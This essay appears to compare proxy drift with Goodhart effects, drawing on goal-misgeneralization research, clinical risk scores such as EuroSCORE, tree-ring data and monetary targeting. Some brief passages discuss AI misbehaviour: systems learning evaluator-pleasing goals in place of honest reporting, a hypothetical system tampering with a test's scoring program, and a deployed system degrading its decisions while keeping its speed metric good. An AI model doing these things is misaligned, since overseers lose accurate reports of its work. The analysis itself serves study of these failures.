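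They tested the idea in three grid worlds: the one with the cheese in the corner, a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, and a maze where the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. In the third, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys would collect more than it needed. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100%.

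With ordinary training, the mouse misgeneralized in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. All the adversarial methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%. The most flexible adversary worked well in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, but only when the researchers gave it the best achievable score on each level. When it had to estimate that score from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in the key maze, because high scores there were hard to reach by chance and the adversary misidentified which levels the mouse was failing.

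These results cover only part of proxy drift. The mix of levels changes, but the true goal and the result of each action on a given level stay the same, so the shift resembles covariate shift. The guarantee applies only to levels the adversary can choose. A hospital that trained a system this way in 2019 would have had no guarantee against a new virus unless its simulator could produce something similar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume a reliable reward signal for the true goal on the distinguishing levels. A stale reward model would violate that assumption, and training with the adversary would then teach the system the stale goal more thoroughly.

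Friedl and colleagues use a more general framework, in which a distribution shift can change how any variable depends on its causes. The framework can therefore represent a jammed gauge as well as a different mix of weather. Their main result concerns training a system to report its beliefs honestly, including about facts its developers can't observe. A system that reports its beliefs and one that predicts what an evaluator would accept can behave identically in training. They prove that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. So the correct feedback that the definition of goal misgeneralization requires doesn't prevent it.

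### Does a stale proxy count as a learned goal?

The best argument for classing drift as goal misgeneralization is that in both cases, goals that used to coincide no longer do. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the pandemic. She usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever she preferred. When the pandemic separates these goals, the assistant keeps booking restaurants even though it knows she wants a video call. As in proxy drift, the failure comes from a change in the environment that nobody's optimization caused.

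Shah and colleagues generalize the example to any feature of the world that stayed fixed during training, such as the absence of a major war. A lender whose goal is "lend to people with high incomes" might make the same loans as one whose goal is "lend to people who will repay", as long as prices are stable. When prices rise, we could say that inflation made income a worse guide to repayment, or that it revealed which of these goals the lender had been pursuing. We can redescribe almost any drift in the second way if we list enough fixed features, including the case of the insects that lay their eggs on roads.

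Describing drift as goal misgeneralization works best when a trained system acts on the proxy, and even then the description can be strained. Shah and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers, including one meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays that appeared to rely partly on which hospital had taken the image. By that standard, a sepsis score that reacted to any fever might have had the goal of detecting fever. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because failures of capability are hard to separate from failures of goal in systems that only classify or predict. If nothing in the sepsis score's inputs could distinguish COVID-19 from sepsis, the score lacked the capability to do so, and changing its goal would not have helped.

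The main argument against calling drift goal misgeneralization is that a stale metric need not involve a learned goal, as the shop's dashboard shows. Even people who act on a stale metric usually have a mistaken belief, not a mistaken goal, and the difference becomes clear when they learn that the metric has failed. The University of Michigan, for instance, could pause its sepsis alerts because it had wanted to find sick patients all along. The agent that followed its partner between the coloured spheres, by contrast, kept following even though it could observe its penalties. Some organisations do behave more like that agent and pursue a number long after everyone knows it has become meaningless, and for them goal misgeneralization is a reasonable analogy.

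Drift and goal misgeneralization therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. In CoinRun, the right-hand end of the level was a good proxy for the coin until the experimenters moved the coin, which they did for reasons unrelated to anyone trying to reach the end of the level. If we count a feature inside a trained system as a proxy, this is drift as well as goal misgeneralization.

But goal misgeneralization can occur without drift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chased it and shields gave protection. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so the agent learned to value shields highly. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, because a monster dies when it hits a shielded agent. It then kept collecting shields when it could have collected more apples. The agent's pursuit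 of shields helped make them useless, which is a Goodhart effect.

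## Documented cases of measures failing without being gamed

In cold northern forests, trees tend to grow wider and denser rings in warm summers, so climate scientists use old rings to estimate temperatures from before people kept thermometer records. At some northern sites this relationship weakened in the later twentieth century, when temperatures rose and tree growth did not keep up. Human activity may well have contributed, but nobody was gaming the measure by trying to change the rings.

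A mild form of optimization could still contribute to the failure. Researchers have reason to choose trees from sites where past growth closely matched measured temperatures. Some of that match will be luck and won't last, as with the monetary aggregates that central banks picked for their steady records. But the loss of a lucky match should produce errors in both directions, and at these sites growth fell short of what the temperature implied.

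Scientists disagree about the cause. One explanation is that warming dried out the soil, so that water now limits growth more than warmth does. That resembles a change in regime, except that it was caused by the climate rather than by selection. Another is that air pollution dimmed the sunlight, so a given temperature now produces less growth. A third is that the apparent change comes from the statistical methods researchers use to remove the effect of a tree's age, in which case the trees' response to temperature may not have changed.

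The cause affects how far to trust the older estimates. If it is dry soil, the same thing could have happened in earlier warm periods, and the rings would make those periods look cooler than they were. If it is modern pollution, estimates for the Middle Ages are probably unaffected.

### Surgery became safer and the EuroSCORE did not notice

The EuroSCORE (European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation) estimates a patient's risk of dying during or soon after heart surgery. It is based on data from patients who had operations in 1995. Doctors use it to decide whether an operation is worth the risk, and health services use it to compare hospitals that treat different kinds of patients. The "logistic" version uses an equation to calculate a percentage risk from factors such as age and kidney function.

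Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, investigated why the logistic version was going wrong. They used records of 317,292 procedures in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011, from all National Health Service hospitals that did such surgery and some private ones. *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* gives these changes over the decade:

| | Start | End |
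|---|---|---|
| Average age | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Share of operations that were only a coronary bypass | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual mortality in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Ratio of actual to predicted deaths | 0.76 | 0.37 |

Predicted risk rose because the patients became older and their operations more complicated. That rise isn't an error if the patients really were at greater risk. If only the mix of patients had changed, the ratio would have stayed near 0.76 and mortality would have risen to about 5.8%. Instead, mortality fell to 2.8%. On average, patients with the same recorded risk were about half as likely to die at the end of the decade as at the start. This is concept drift, and the change in the mix of patients partly hid it by keeping the number of deaths from falling further.

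The cause was probably better care. The slides *monitoring the performance of cardiac surgeons* credit better surgical tools and better treatment after the operation. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model*, a study from a Dutch hospital, also attributes the old score's overly high predictions to better care around the time of surgery.

The improvement varied by risk factor. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the weight of each risk factor change over time. The weight for the urgency of the operation stayed fairly stable, but poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber and surgery on the aorta in the chest came to add less risk than the original equation assigned them.

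Throughout the decade, the score remained good at ranking patients by risk, an ability called discrimination. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. But the score lost calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. Surgeons could still use it to judge which of two patients was in more danger, but it no longer reliably predicted a patient's chance of dying.

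### What the old score did to hospital comparisons

Suppose a hospital with an average mix of patients had a mortality of 4% at the end of the decade, when the national figure was 2.8%. The EuroSCORE would have predicted 7.6%, so the hospital would appear to have prevented almost half of the expected deaths. But it would have had 43% more deaths than an average hospital with the same patients.

In *Logistic, additive or historical*, Keogh (2006) warned that neither version of the EuroSCORE was robust enough for comparing individual surgeons.

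Lowering all the predictions by the same proportion would correct the average but not necessarily the comparison. Imagine that the score predicts a mortality of 4% for routine operations and 16% for operations on the aorta, and that the true figures for a competent surgeon have fallen to 2% and 4%. Two equally competent hospitals then get different results:

| | Predicted | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
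| 10% of operations on the aorta | 5.2% | 2.2% | 0.42 |
| 50% of operations on the aorta | 10% | 3% | 0.30 |

The second hospital looks almost 30% better because it does more of the operations whose risk has fallen most. Halving every prediction would double both ratios and leave the relative gap between them unchanged.

Later comparisons used updated predictions. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* applies its methods to 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals in England and Wales between April 2015 and March 2018, using a recalibrated EuroSCORE. Average mortality had fallen to 1.8% by then.

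### Were surgeons optimizing the score?

Surgeons were certainly under pressure over their results. Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2003), in *Surgeon specific mortality in adult cardiac surgery*, note that the British government had committed to publishing individual surgeons' mortality data after failures in the oversight of hospitals. Hickey, Cosgriff and Bridgewater, in *Monitoring performance of cardiac surgery*, report that publication of mortality rates began in 2001 for named hospitals and in 2005 for named consultants. Almost all of the decade that Hickey and colleagues studied therefore falls within the period of public comparison.

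Surgeons could have responded by recording more risk factors. This would raise predicted mortality and improve the ratio without saving any more patients, which would be a clear case of adversarial Goodhart.

The figures put a rough limit on how much this could explain. Suppose that the entire rise in average predicted risk, from 5.6% to 7.6%, came from exaggerated records, and that patients were really no sicker than before. With the prediction put back to 5.6%, the final ratio would be 0.50 instead of 0.37. Exaggeration could then account for about a third of the fall from 0.76, and the rest would remain. The true share is probably smaller, since the patients were older and fewer of them had a simple bypass, and it is difficult to exaggerate someone's age. (The limit would be too low if patients had actually become healthier.)

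Results for the oldest patients support the same conclusion. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers operations in the United Kingdom from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 80 or over, average predicted risk rose only slightly, from 14.2% to 15.0%, while mortality halved from 8.9% to 4.4%. Recording more risk factors could not alone have produced this result.

Surgeons worried about their published results might also have turned away patients who looked frail in ways that the score doesn't record. Mortality among patients with the same score would then fall, even though surgery was no safer. This response is harder to rule out than the first because better care could produce the same national averages.

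It is also possible that publication worked as intended, and surgeons took more care because people were watching. In that case, the pressure helped to make the EuroSCORE wrong by improving care. Patients survived who would previously have died, and an equation fitted to data from 1995 didn't allow for that. This would be a performative effect of the comparisons, but it would be odd to call it a Goodhart effect, because hospitals' results and the quality of their care improved together.

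Some of the fall in mortality would surely have happened without publication. The ratio was already 0.76 in the first year of the data, when hospital results had only just begun to appear. *EuroSCORE II*, the paper that introduced a replacement model, reports a mortality of 3.9% among its new patients, compared with 4.6% in the 1995 data, even though more of the new patients had severe heart failure, kidney problems and lung disease. Those patients came from 43 countries, and British league tables are unlikely to have had much influence on most of them. The EuroSCORE is therefore a strong case of drift, although publication may explain part of the fall.

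### A changing population that did little harm

EuroSCORE II, the replacement model, also overpredicted deaths in the Netherlands, but apparently for a different reason. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tracked the model's predictions across 103,404 Dutch procedures from 2013 to 2019. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths in three-month periods ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, compared with 1.06 in the data used to develop the model.

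The mix of Dutch patients changed considerably during those seven years. The share of operations that were elective fell from 75% to 54%, and the share of patients with little or no heart failure rose from 27% to 33%. Yet van Dijk and colleagues found no substantial change in the model's performance. Its predictions were too high at the beginning and remained too high throughout.

Most of that error was present from the start of the Dutch data, because the model was applied to a population with lower mortality than the one it came from, and so it isn't drift over time. Hospitals that discover such an error ten years after adopting a model may easily assume that the model has gone out of date. They need measurements from several dates to find out whether it was ever accurate.

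EuroSCORE II already includes these characteristics, so its predictions could change as the patients did, just as a user who records group membership can account for a change in the mix of groups. Some changes in the Dutch data may also have offset one another, since more urgent surgery raises the predicted risk and milder heart failure lowers it.

### Seven models of kidney injury

The EuroSCORE was in public use while it drifted, which is why the causes are hard to separate. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, avoided much of this problem by testing their models retrospectively, so the predictions could not have affected how doctors treated the patients. They built seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to predict which patients would suddenly lose kidney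 function in hospital, then tested the models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

All seven models kept their ability to rank patients by risk but came to overpredict kidney injury. The regression models overpredicted the most, and the problem grew over the years, while overprediction by the machine-learning models stayed small. Two of the machine-learning models, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network, also remained well calibrated over a wider range of predicted risks.

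Davis and colleagues connected the drift with two changes. The overall rate of kidney injury changed, and this was strongly linked to the models' growing overprediction. The relationships between patients' characteristics and kidney injury also changed, and this coincided with the differences between the models. Both links make sense, because any model that learned the old rate will overpredict a condition that becomes rarer in everyone, but if one characteristic becomes less dangerous, each model's error depends on how heavily it relied on that characteristic.

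A proxy that loses its calibration can still rank patients correctly, so drift can make it invalid for one use but not another. Suppose the odds of kidney injury halve for every patient. A predicted risk of 20% now corresponds to a true risk of about 11%, and a predicted 10% to about 5%, but the order of the patients is unchanged. If a hospital sends the ten patients with the highest scores to a specialist each day, the drift doesn't affect who gets seen. If it treats every patient with a score above 10%, it now treats many whose true risk is between 5% and 10%, whom it had meant to leave untreated.

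The related *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis by Davis (2017), adds models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Here too, calibration got worse under every method while ranking held up, and models overpredicted risk as event rates fell. Among the mortality models, changes in the mix of patients had less effect on the random forest, the neural network, and one regression with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small. The random forest and neural network may have learned more about how risk factors combine because they are more flexible, but relying less heavily on any one characteristic may protect a model just as well.

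Nobody could have been gaming a kidney-injury model that researchers built from old records. It is less clear that nobody was optimizing the death rates. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* reports that the VA began measuring and reporting risk-adjusted mortality in intensive care in 2005, in order to assess and improve performance. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) developed their models on admissions from 2006, so these hospitals were already under pressure to reduce deaths.

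That pressure was on a different measure. If it led staff to save more lives, the research models lost calibration because of an effort unrelated to them, just as the lender's credit score became less accurate when phone companies wrote off late bills. By the counterfactual test, this is drift. But a Goodhart effect on one measure can cause drift in another. This would have happened here if hospitals also changed how they recorded illnesses to improve their official results, because the research models would have used the altered records.

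The official VA model's managers, by contrast, recalibrated it every year to allow for changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes. This is some evidence that drift was a regular problem, although annual recalibration could equally have been a precaution.

### Models that doctors were using

A research model that nobody uses is good for isolating drift but may not represent the systems that hospitals run. *Validation is not enough* follows clinical AI systems after deployment and reports a similar order of events. Calibration got worse first and by more. The systems' ability to rank patients stayed acceptable for long periods, so staff who monitored only ranking would have had no warning that calibration was getting worse.

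Its account of the causes differs from that of Davis and colleagues. Missing inputs, data delays and changes in which features were available had the stronger links with the loss of calibration, and they often came first. Changes in demographics and in how common the outcomes were had weaker and less consistent links. Of the three sources of drift, this points more to the measuring instrument than to the patients.

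The two findings are compatible. Davis and colleagues studied one health system's records after the fact, when late results had presumably arrived, whereas a system in daily use has only the data available at the time. The newer finding is also only an association, and a hospital in upheaval might have both late data and unusual patients.

Another possible cause is the use of the model itself. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* is a plan for updating T-MACS, an algorithm that helps emergency doctors diagnose acute heart problems. It includes a warning that using the algorithm can make it less accurate by changing both the mix of cases and the relationship between the predictors and the outcome. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a heart attack, and the extra care they receive as a result prevents half of the attacks. Ten patients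 then have a heart attack instead of twenty, and the model appears to have predicted twice as many as it should, even though its predictions were accurate for patients who didn't receive the extra care.

This is a performative effect, and studies of deployed systems that don't separate it from drift will tend to overstate the amount of drift.

### Anecdotes from automated decision systems

Evidence from newer AI systems is much more limited. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven ways that systems making long chains of decisions have failed in commercial use. Pandey is an independent researcher who does not name the systems, gives few figures, and uses these accounts to support a monitoring framework he is proposing. The accounts can illustrate what drift might look like in such systems, but they cannot show how often it occurs.

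In the account closest to drift, a system used profiles from another service to decide whether to approve requests. When that service began to time out occasionally, the system filled the gaps with old or default values without logging an error, and wrong approvals rose slightly for one group of requests. The profile was a proxy for the applicant's actual situation, and it lost validity because the lookup had become unreliable, not because applicants had learned to exploit it.

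Another of Pandey's accounts is harder to classify. A system had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When traffic was heavy, it skipped some of its inputs or switched to a simpler model to meet the limit, so its decisions got worse while its measured speed stayed good. If speed is the proxy and good service the goal, this is a Goodhart effect set off by an outside event. The surge in traffic came from outside, which suggests drift, but it did damage only because the designers had told the system to optimize its speed above everything else.

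A third account clearly involves optimization. A system that ranked content for engagement got more clicks, but the content became more sensational and repetitive, and users' trust and retention declined. Pandey identifies this as Goodhart's law. The trend was gradual and took several weeks to detect. On a chart it would have looked much like drift, so a slow decline alone is not evidence that nobody was optimizing.

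### When improvement wears out the measure

Surgeons were trying to keep patients alive, and as they got better at it, the EuroSCORE, a benchmark from 1995, became too lenient. The case leaves open whether trying to improve at the real task, in surgery or in other fields, counts as optimization pressure on every measure of that task.

Tests of AI systems raise the question more directly, because developers train the systems to be more capable in general. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the longest of which takes a skilled person ten hours. One system completes 97 of them and its successor completes 98. The successor might be slightly better, or it might be able to manage month-long projects, which the test doesn't include. The difference of one task could also easily be due to chance. The score was informative when systems completed half the tasks, but it no longer is because they can now do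 nearly all of them.

The successor would have become too capable for this test to measure even if the developers had never run it, so the loss of validity is drift by the counterfactual test. It would be extremal Goodhart if the developers had used the test to choose between versions of the system and had pushed the score into a range where it no longer tracked ability. In practice, both probably occur, since developers train for general ability and also monitor well-known tests.

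It is more sensible to count an action as optimization pressure only if people took it because of the measure. There is a case for counting general training too, since it does raise scores on the test. But then anyone who pursues a goal would be putting pressure on every proxy for it, and surgeons would have been optimizing the EuroSCORE ratio by washing their hands. Hardly any measure of human activity could drift under that definition, so the distinction between drift and optimization would be useful only in cases like the forests.

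Cheating on the same test would be a separate failure. Suppose a system completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly and gets another 15 marked correct by tampering with the scoring program. Its score is 75% if the tampering counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and about 71% if the examiners exclude those tasks. Adding longer tasks would help with a test that systems have outgrown, but it would not settle which of these three figures is right. A test can have both problems at once, and a single unreliable score is not enough to identify the cause.

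### How far the cases show that drift is common

Of these cases, the kidney-injury models are the clearest example of a measured failure without gaming. Their equations were fixed, they were tested on nine years of later data, and no one acted on their predictions. Gaming is even easier to rule out for the tree rings, but scientists disagree about what went wrong. The EuroSCORE and the deployed clinical systems are mixed cases, although for the EuroSCORE the fall in mortality seems too large and too widespread for gaming to explain most of it.

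These cases show that drift happens and can be large, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Researchers had reason to study the EuroSCORE because people had already noticed that its predictions were too high. A score that still worked after ten years would attract less attention, and a paper about it would be harder to publish. The Dutch study, a partial exception, found that a model's errors were fairly steady.

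Davis and colleagues' tests of seven models are also closer to one observation of drift than to seven, because they used the same patients in the same hospitals. A single fall in the rate of kidney injury could make all seven models overestimate the risk.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, which are unusual in recording both the prediction and what happened to the patient. Drift may therefore look like a medical problem only because it is easier to see there. A company that scores job applicants never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so its measure could drift for years without anyone finding out. To estimate fairly how common drift is, researchers would have to choose a set of proxies before anyone knew how they would turn out, then follow all of them.

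## How to tell drift from the effects of using a measure

Tracking a proxy over time would show whether it failed, but not whether it would have failed if nobody had optimized for it. Researchers therefore need a comparison, such as a place where nobody used the proxy or the periods before and after its use changed. The monetary relationships behind Goodhart's law are a good first example because economists had two decades of quarterly data and urgently wanted to know why the relationships had failed.

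Many of these relationships were money-demand equations, which predict how much money people and firms will hold at given levels of income and interest rates. As long as such an equation is stable, a central bank can use the growth of the money supply (M) as a guide to the growth of incomes and prices (G).

### Britain after 1971

In 1971 Britain introduced Competition and Credit Control, a system that ended ceilings on bank lending and was meant to rely on more flexible interest rates instead. Banks could now compete harder for deposits and loans, so a given stock of money might no longer imply the same level of spending. If this change broke the money-demand relationships, they would have broken even without a target for money.

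The rival explanation is that targeting broke the statistical relationships. *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* shows that the Bank of England and the Treasury were following unpublished objectives from 1971, although the government did not publish a money supply target until 1976, the year after Goodhart's remark. Targeting and deregulation therefore began in the same year, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

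In April 1970 the Chancellor, Roy Jenkins, limited domestic credit expansion (roughly, the growth of credit from sources within the country) to £900 million. *The long road to 1981* stresses that this was not a target for the money supply, though some commentators took it for one. If it had been, economists could have observed a year of targeting before deregulation, and even one year would have helped them tell drift from the effects of targeting.

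A better clue is that the authorities seem to have applied little pressure. The money supply grew at an unprecedented rate in 1972–73 despite the objectives, and *The long road to 1981* notes that raising interest rates had become politically unacceptable. The public also couldn't react to a target it didn't know about. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart suggests that authorities who set a target want to show they have met it, and so may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by others. An unpublished target gives them less reason to do either.

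Deregulation therefore seems the better explanation for Britain, but the case still isn't a clear example of drift, because the deregulation policy, Competition and Credit Control, was itself a new method of monetary control. To apply the counterfactual test, we would have to imagine the authorities deregulating the banks without trying to control money, and they might not have deregulated at all in that case.

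### The missing money in the United States

Goldfeld (1976), in *The Case of the Missing Money*, investigated a similar failure in the United States. Using data from 1952 to 1973, he fitted an equation that predicted M1 (currency plus demand deposits, which are mostly checking accounts) from national product, interest rates and the previous quarter's M1. He then ran the equation forward, using its own prediction for the previous quarter instead of the actual figure. By the second quarter of 1976 it predicted 9.8% more money than people held, a gap of nearly $30 billion. The same kind of equation, fitted to data up to mid-1971 and run forward for the same number of quarters, ended with an error of only 2.6%.

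There were many outside causes in those years, including the worst recession since the war, double-digit inflation, the highest interest rates in many years and several new kinds of bank account. Goldfeld found that the equation for currency still worked reasonably well, but that businesses and households were both holding less in demand deposits than predicted.

Some of the money had moved into the new accounts. Deposits in interest-bearing accounts that people could use much like checking accounts rose from about $200 million in mid-1974 to $1.6 billion in 1976. Business savings accounts, which regulators first allowed in November 1975, held over $6.5 billion within a year. Only part of this money came from demand deposits. Goldfeld estimated that the new accounts, together with a fall in the balances that banks required borrowers to keep, explained $5–6 billion of the shortfall, or roughly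 20% of the error in one of his better equations.

He thought other innovations explained some of the rest but could not measure them. For example, someone who knows that the bank will cover an overdrawn account can safely keep less money in it, even if they never overdraw. Data on overdraft borrowing would miss this effect.

The Federal Reserve had target ranges for the growth of both M1 and M2 (M1 plus time deposits, such as savings accounts). The M1 equation failed, but the M2 equation's error in mid-1976 was only 0.8%, which suggests that targeting alone did not cause the failure. Financial innovation fits this result better, because money that moves from a checking account to a savings account leaves M1 but stays in M2. The evidence is modest, since the Federal Reserve may have cared more about M1. Goldfeld also warned against treating the M2 result as a solution, partly because his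 equations for M2 and for time deposits were inconsistent with each other.

Financial innovation may also have depended on policy. Central banks raise interest rates to slow the growth of money, and high rates give a firm more reason not to leave cash in an account that pays nothing. If firms adopted new ways to manage cash for this reason, some of the innovation was a response to control.

Goldfeld concluded that the relationship had shifted but did not determine why. He could have reduced the final error by at least $5 billion, and perhaps $8 or $9 billion, by choosing different equations after seeing the data, but he called this "obviously silly". The same problem arises in explaining any failed proxy, because someone who tries enough possible causes will eventually find one that fits.

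Economists had a similar argument about the 1980s, when income grew more slowly relative to the money supply than it had before, and models predicted too much inflation. Gavin and Dewald, in *The Effect of Disinflationary Policies on Monetary Velocity*, asked whether deregulation or the policy of reducing inflation was responsible. They reported that earlier studies, which used American data from 1959 onwards, had found little effect from the policy.

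### Relationships that survive a change of policy

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that statistical models of the economy will be wrong about the effects of a new policy if people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. The relationships in such a model come from a period when people expected the old policy, and they can change when people learn about the new one. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the critique but is somewhat more general, because it also covers what the authorities do.

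Suppose people hold four units less money for each percentage point they expect next quarter's interest rate to be above its average. They know that the central bank changes rates slowly, so 90% of any gap between today's rate and the average will remain next quarter. An economist who compares money holdings with today's interest rate will find a slope of −3.6. If the central bank starts reversing its changes faster, so that only 50% of the gap remains, the slope becomes −2. The economist's old equation is now wrong, even though people still respond to expected rates in the same way.

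In 1983 the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced a concept, superexogeneity, that makes this possibility testable. The interest rate is superexogenous in the money equation if two conditions hold. Economists must be able to estimate the equation without also modelling how the interest rate is set, and the equation must stay the same when that process changes. A test goes roughly as follows:

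1. Estimate the relationship of interest, which here is between money and the interest rate.
2. Separately, model how the interest rate moves over time, which reflects the central bank's policy.
3. Find the dates when the second model changed, such as the fall from 90% to 50%.
4. Check whether the relationship between money and the interest rate changed at those dates.

If the policy clearly changed and the slope stayed at −3.6, the change did not break the relationship, unless something else cancelled its effect. If the policy never changed, the test can't show anything. If the policy and the slope changed together, the policy may be responsible, but so may anything else that happened at the time, such as the deregulation of British banks. The test can therefore provide good evidence that a policy did *not* break a relationship, but only weak evidence that it did.

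The result also applies only to the kinds of policy change in the data. A money-demand equation that held through ordinary changes in interest rates might still fail once the central bank made money its target. A school test that stayed informative through several changes of curriculum might stop being informative if schools began paying teachers by its results.

Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the economics literature in the 1990s and found almost no evidence that the Lucas critique had applied in practice. This is a reason to doubt that targeting was the main cause of the monetary breakdowns. It is a weaker reason to doubt Goodhart's law in general, because people who hold money have little to gain from misleading a central bank, whereas a loan applicant can gain a lot from misleading a lender.

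### Changing the predictions on purpose

Someone who runs a prediction model can deliberately change its predictions and see whether the data respond, whereas economists usually have to wait for a government to change its policy. This helps because a model and an outside event can cause the same kinds of shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the two by their source. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) represents incoming data as a mixture of both, which is realistic but leaves the user to find out how much each contributes.

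In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Brandon Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. Imagine a lender that suspects that approving people with a certain income attracts more applicants like them. The lender divides incomes into a low band and a high band. It starts by approving everyone in the low band and rejecting everyone in the high band, then swaps the bands after every 1,000 applicants. If approvals attract similar people, each band's share of applicants will rise while the lender is approving it. A recession might also bring in more low-income applicants, but there would be no reason to expect their number to rise and fall with the lender's schedule.

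The detector compares the first 100 and last 100 cases in each block to measure how the density of cases changed. After 100,000 cases, it tests whether the changes differed between cases where the imposed prediction matched the true class and cases where it did not. A significant difference suggests that the predictions are influencing the data.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data, with 50 runs for each setting. In one set of experiments, predictions made similar cases rarer. The method detected this effect in every run at the second-highest strength and in half the runs when the effect was a tenth as strong. At the weakest setting, it raised an alarm in only 4% of runs, compared with 10% when there was no effect.

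Across all the experiments, the detector raised false alarms in 0–20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they had set the significance threshold at 1%, so some of the rates were much higher than expected. The detector worked well under most outside changes, but less well when sudden changes happened more often than the lender swapped the bands. The researchers note that it would also fail if a group of cases gradually moved from one band to the other within a single block.

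They compared the checkerboard with two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which here monitored changes in the features, was better than the checkerboard at detecting drift caused by a model. DDM, which detects rising errors, never found this drift, because a model can influence the data without becoming less accurate. Neither detector can tell a model's influence from an outside change.

The checkerboard works best when it makes all the predictions. When the researchers gave a quarter of the cases to a model that itself influenced the data, detection became noticeably worse, because the model soon brought the population to a stable state in which its influence caused no further change. A company that runs the test years after introducing a model may therefore find little sign of the model's influence, even if the model has already greatly changed the company's customer base.

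No real dataset with known effects of this kind existed, so the researchers added simulated effects to three real ones. The detector was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan data, except when the effect was weakest. It failed on the credit card transactions, of which only 0.172% belonged to the rarer class. All the simulations modeled influence as a change in how often each kind of case occurs. They don't show whether the method would work for the bank whose high interest rates make applicants default, since those applicants' features might not change.

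The biggest obstacle is that the method requires deliberate mistakes. A video service might accept mistakes in a small share of its recommendations, but a hospital can't give patients wrong diagnoses to find out whether using its sepsis score has changed the ward.

### Comparing with places that never used the proxy

A hospital could instead hide predictions from staff for a random sample of patients. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of a group of patients will have a heart attack, but only 7% do among those whose doctors see the prediction. The model may have drifted, or the doctors may have acted on its warnings. If 14% of the patients whose predictions were hidden have a heart attack, the model now overpredicts by 6 percentage points even when it doesn't influence care, and showing doctors the predictions lowers the heart attack rate by another 7 points.

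The group whose predictions are hidden would have to be fairly large. With 100 patients, a result of 14% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 21%, so the model might not have drifted. With 1,000 patients, the range is about 12% to 16%. Hiding predictions is also hard to justify unless doctors are unsure whether seeing them helps.

When researchers can't hide predictions, they can instead compare places that used a proxy with places that never did. They still need records of both the proxy and the goal from the places that never used it, so someone usually has to calculate the score there without acting on it.

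The comparison should also start from new data collected just before the proxy is put to use, because some of the good record that led an organisation to adopt it may be luck, as with the monetary aggregates that central banks picked. Suppose the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.80 in the records that led a company to adopt the proxy, but only 0.72 in new data from just before the company started using it. Starting from 0.80 would count the drop of 0.08 as an effect of using the proxy, even though it happened before anyone used it.

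Such comparisons also go wrong when using a proxy in one place affects its validity in another. Suppose some lenders start to use a credit score, and applicants open extra credit lines to improve it. The same people apply to other lenders, so the score becomes less valid there too, although those lenders never used it. If drift lowers the correlation by 0.05 everywhere, and gaming lowers it by 0.20 at the lenders that use the score and by 0.10 at the others, the comparison gives the wrong answer:

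| | True loss at lenders using the score | Loss suggested by the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Use of the score | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Drift now looks three times its true size, and the effect of using the score looks half its true size. The error can also go the other way. If people who are good at gaming the score leave the other lenders for those that use it, the score may stay as accurate as before at the lenders they left. In the comparison, there would then appear to be no drift, and use of the score would appear to have caused the whole loss of 0.25.

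Researchers can reduce spillovers by comparing places that are far apart, but distant places tend to differ in other ways. For example, publishing British surgeons' results would hardly have affected patients in another country, but surgery there may have been improving at a different rate. The best comparison group is similar people who have no contact with anyone using the proxy, but there may be no such group for a proxy as widespread as a national credit score.

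### What monitoring can miss without outcomes

All these comparisons require outcomes, which may take a long time to arrive. A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer complains weeks later. In the meantime it can watch for changes in the payments' features and in the scores its model gives them. But a fixed model gives payments with the same features the same score. If 300 of every 1,000 payments with a certain score used to be fraudulent and 600 are now, the bank will see no difference until the complaints arrive.

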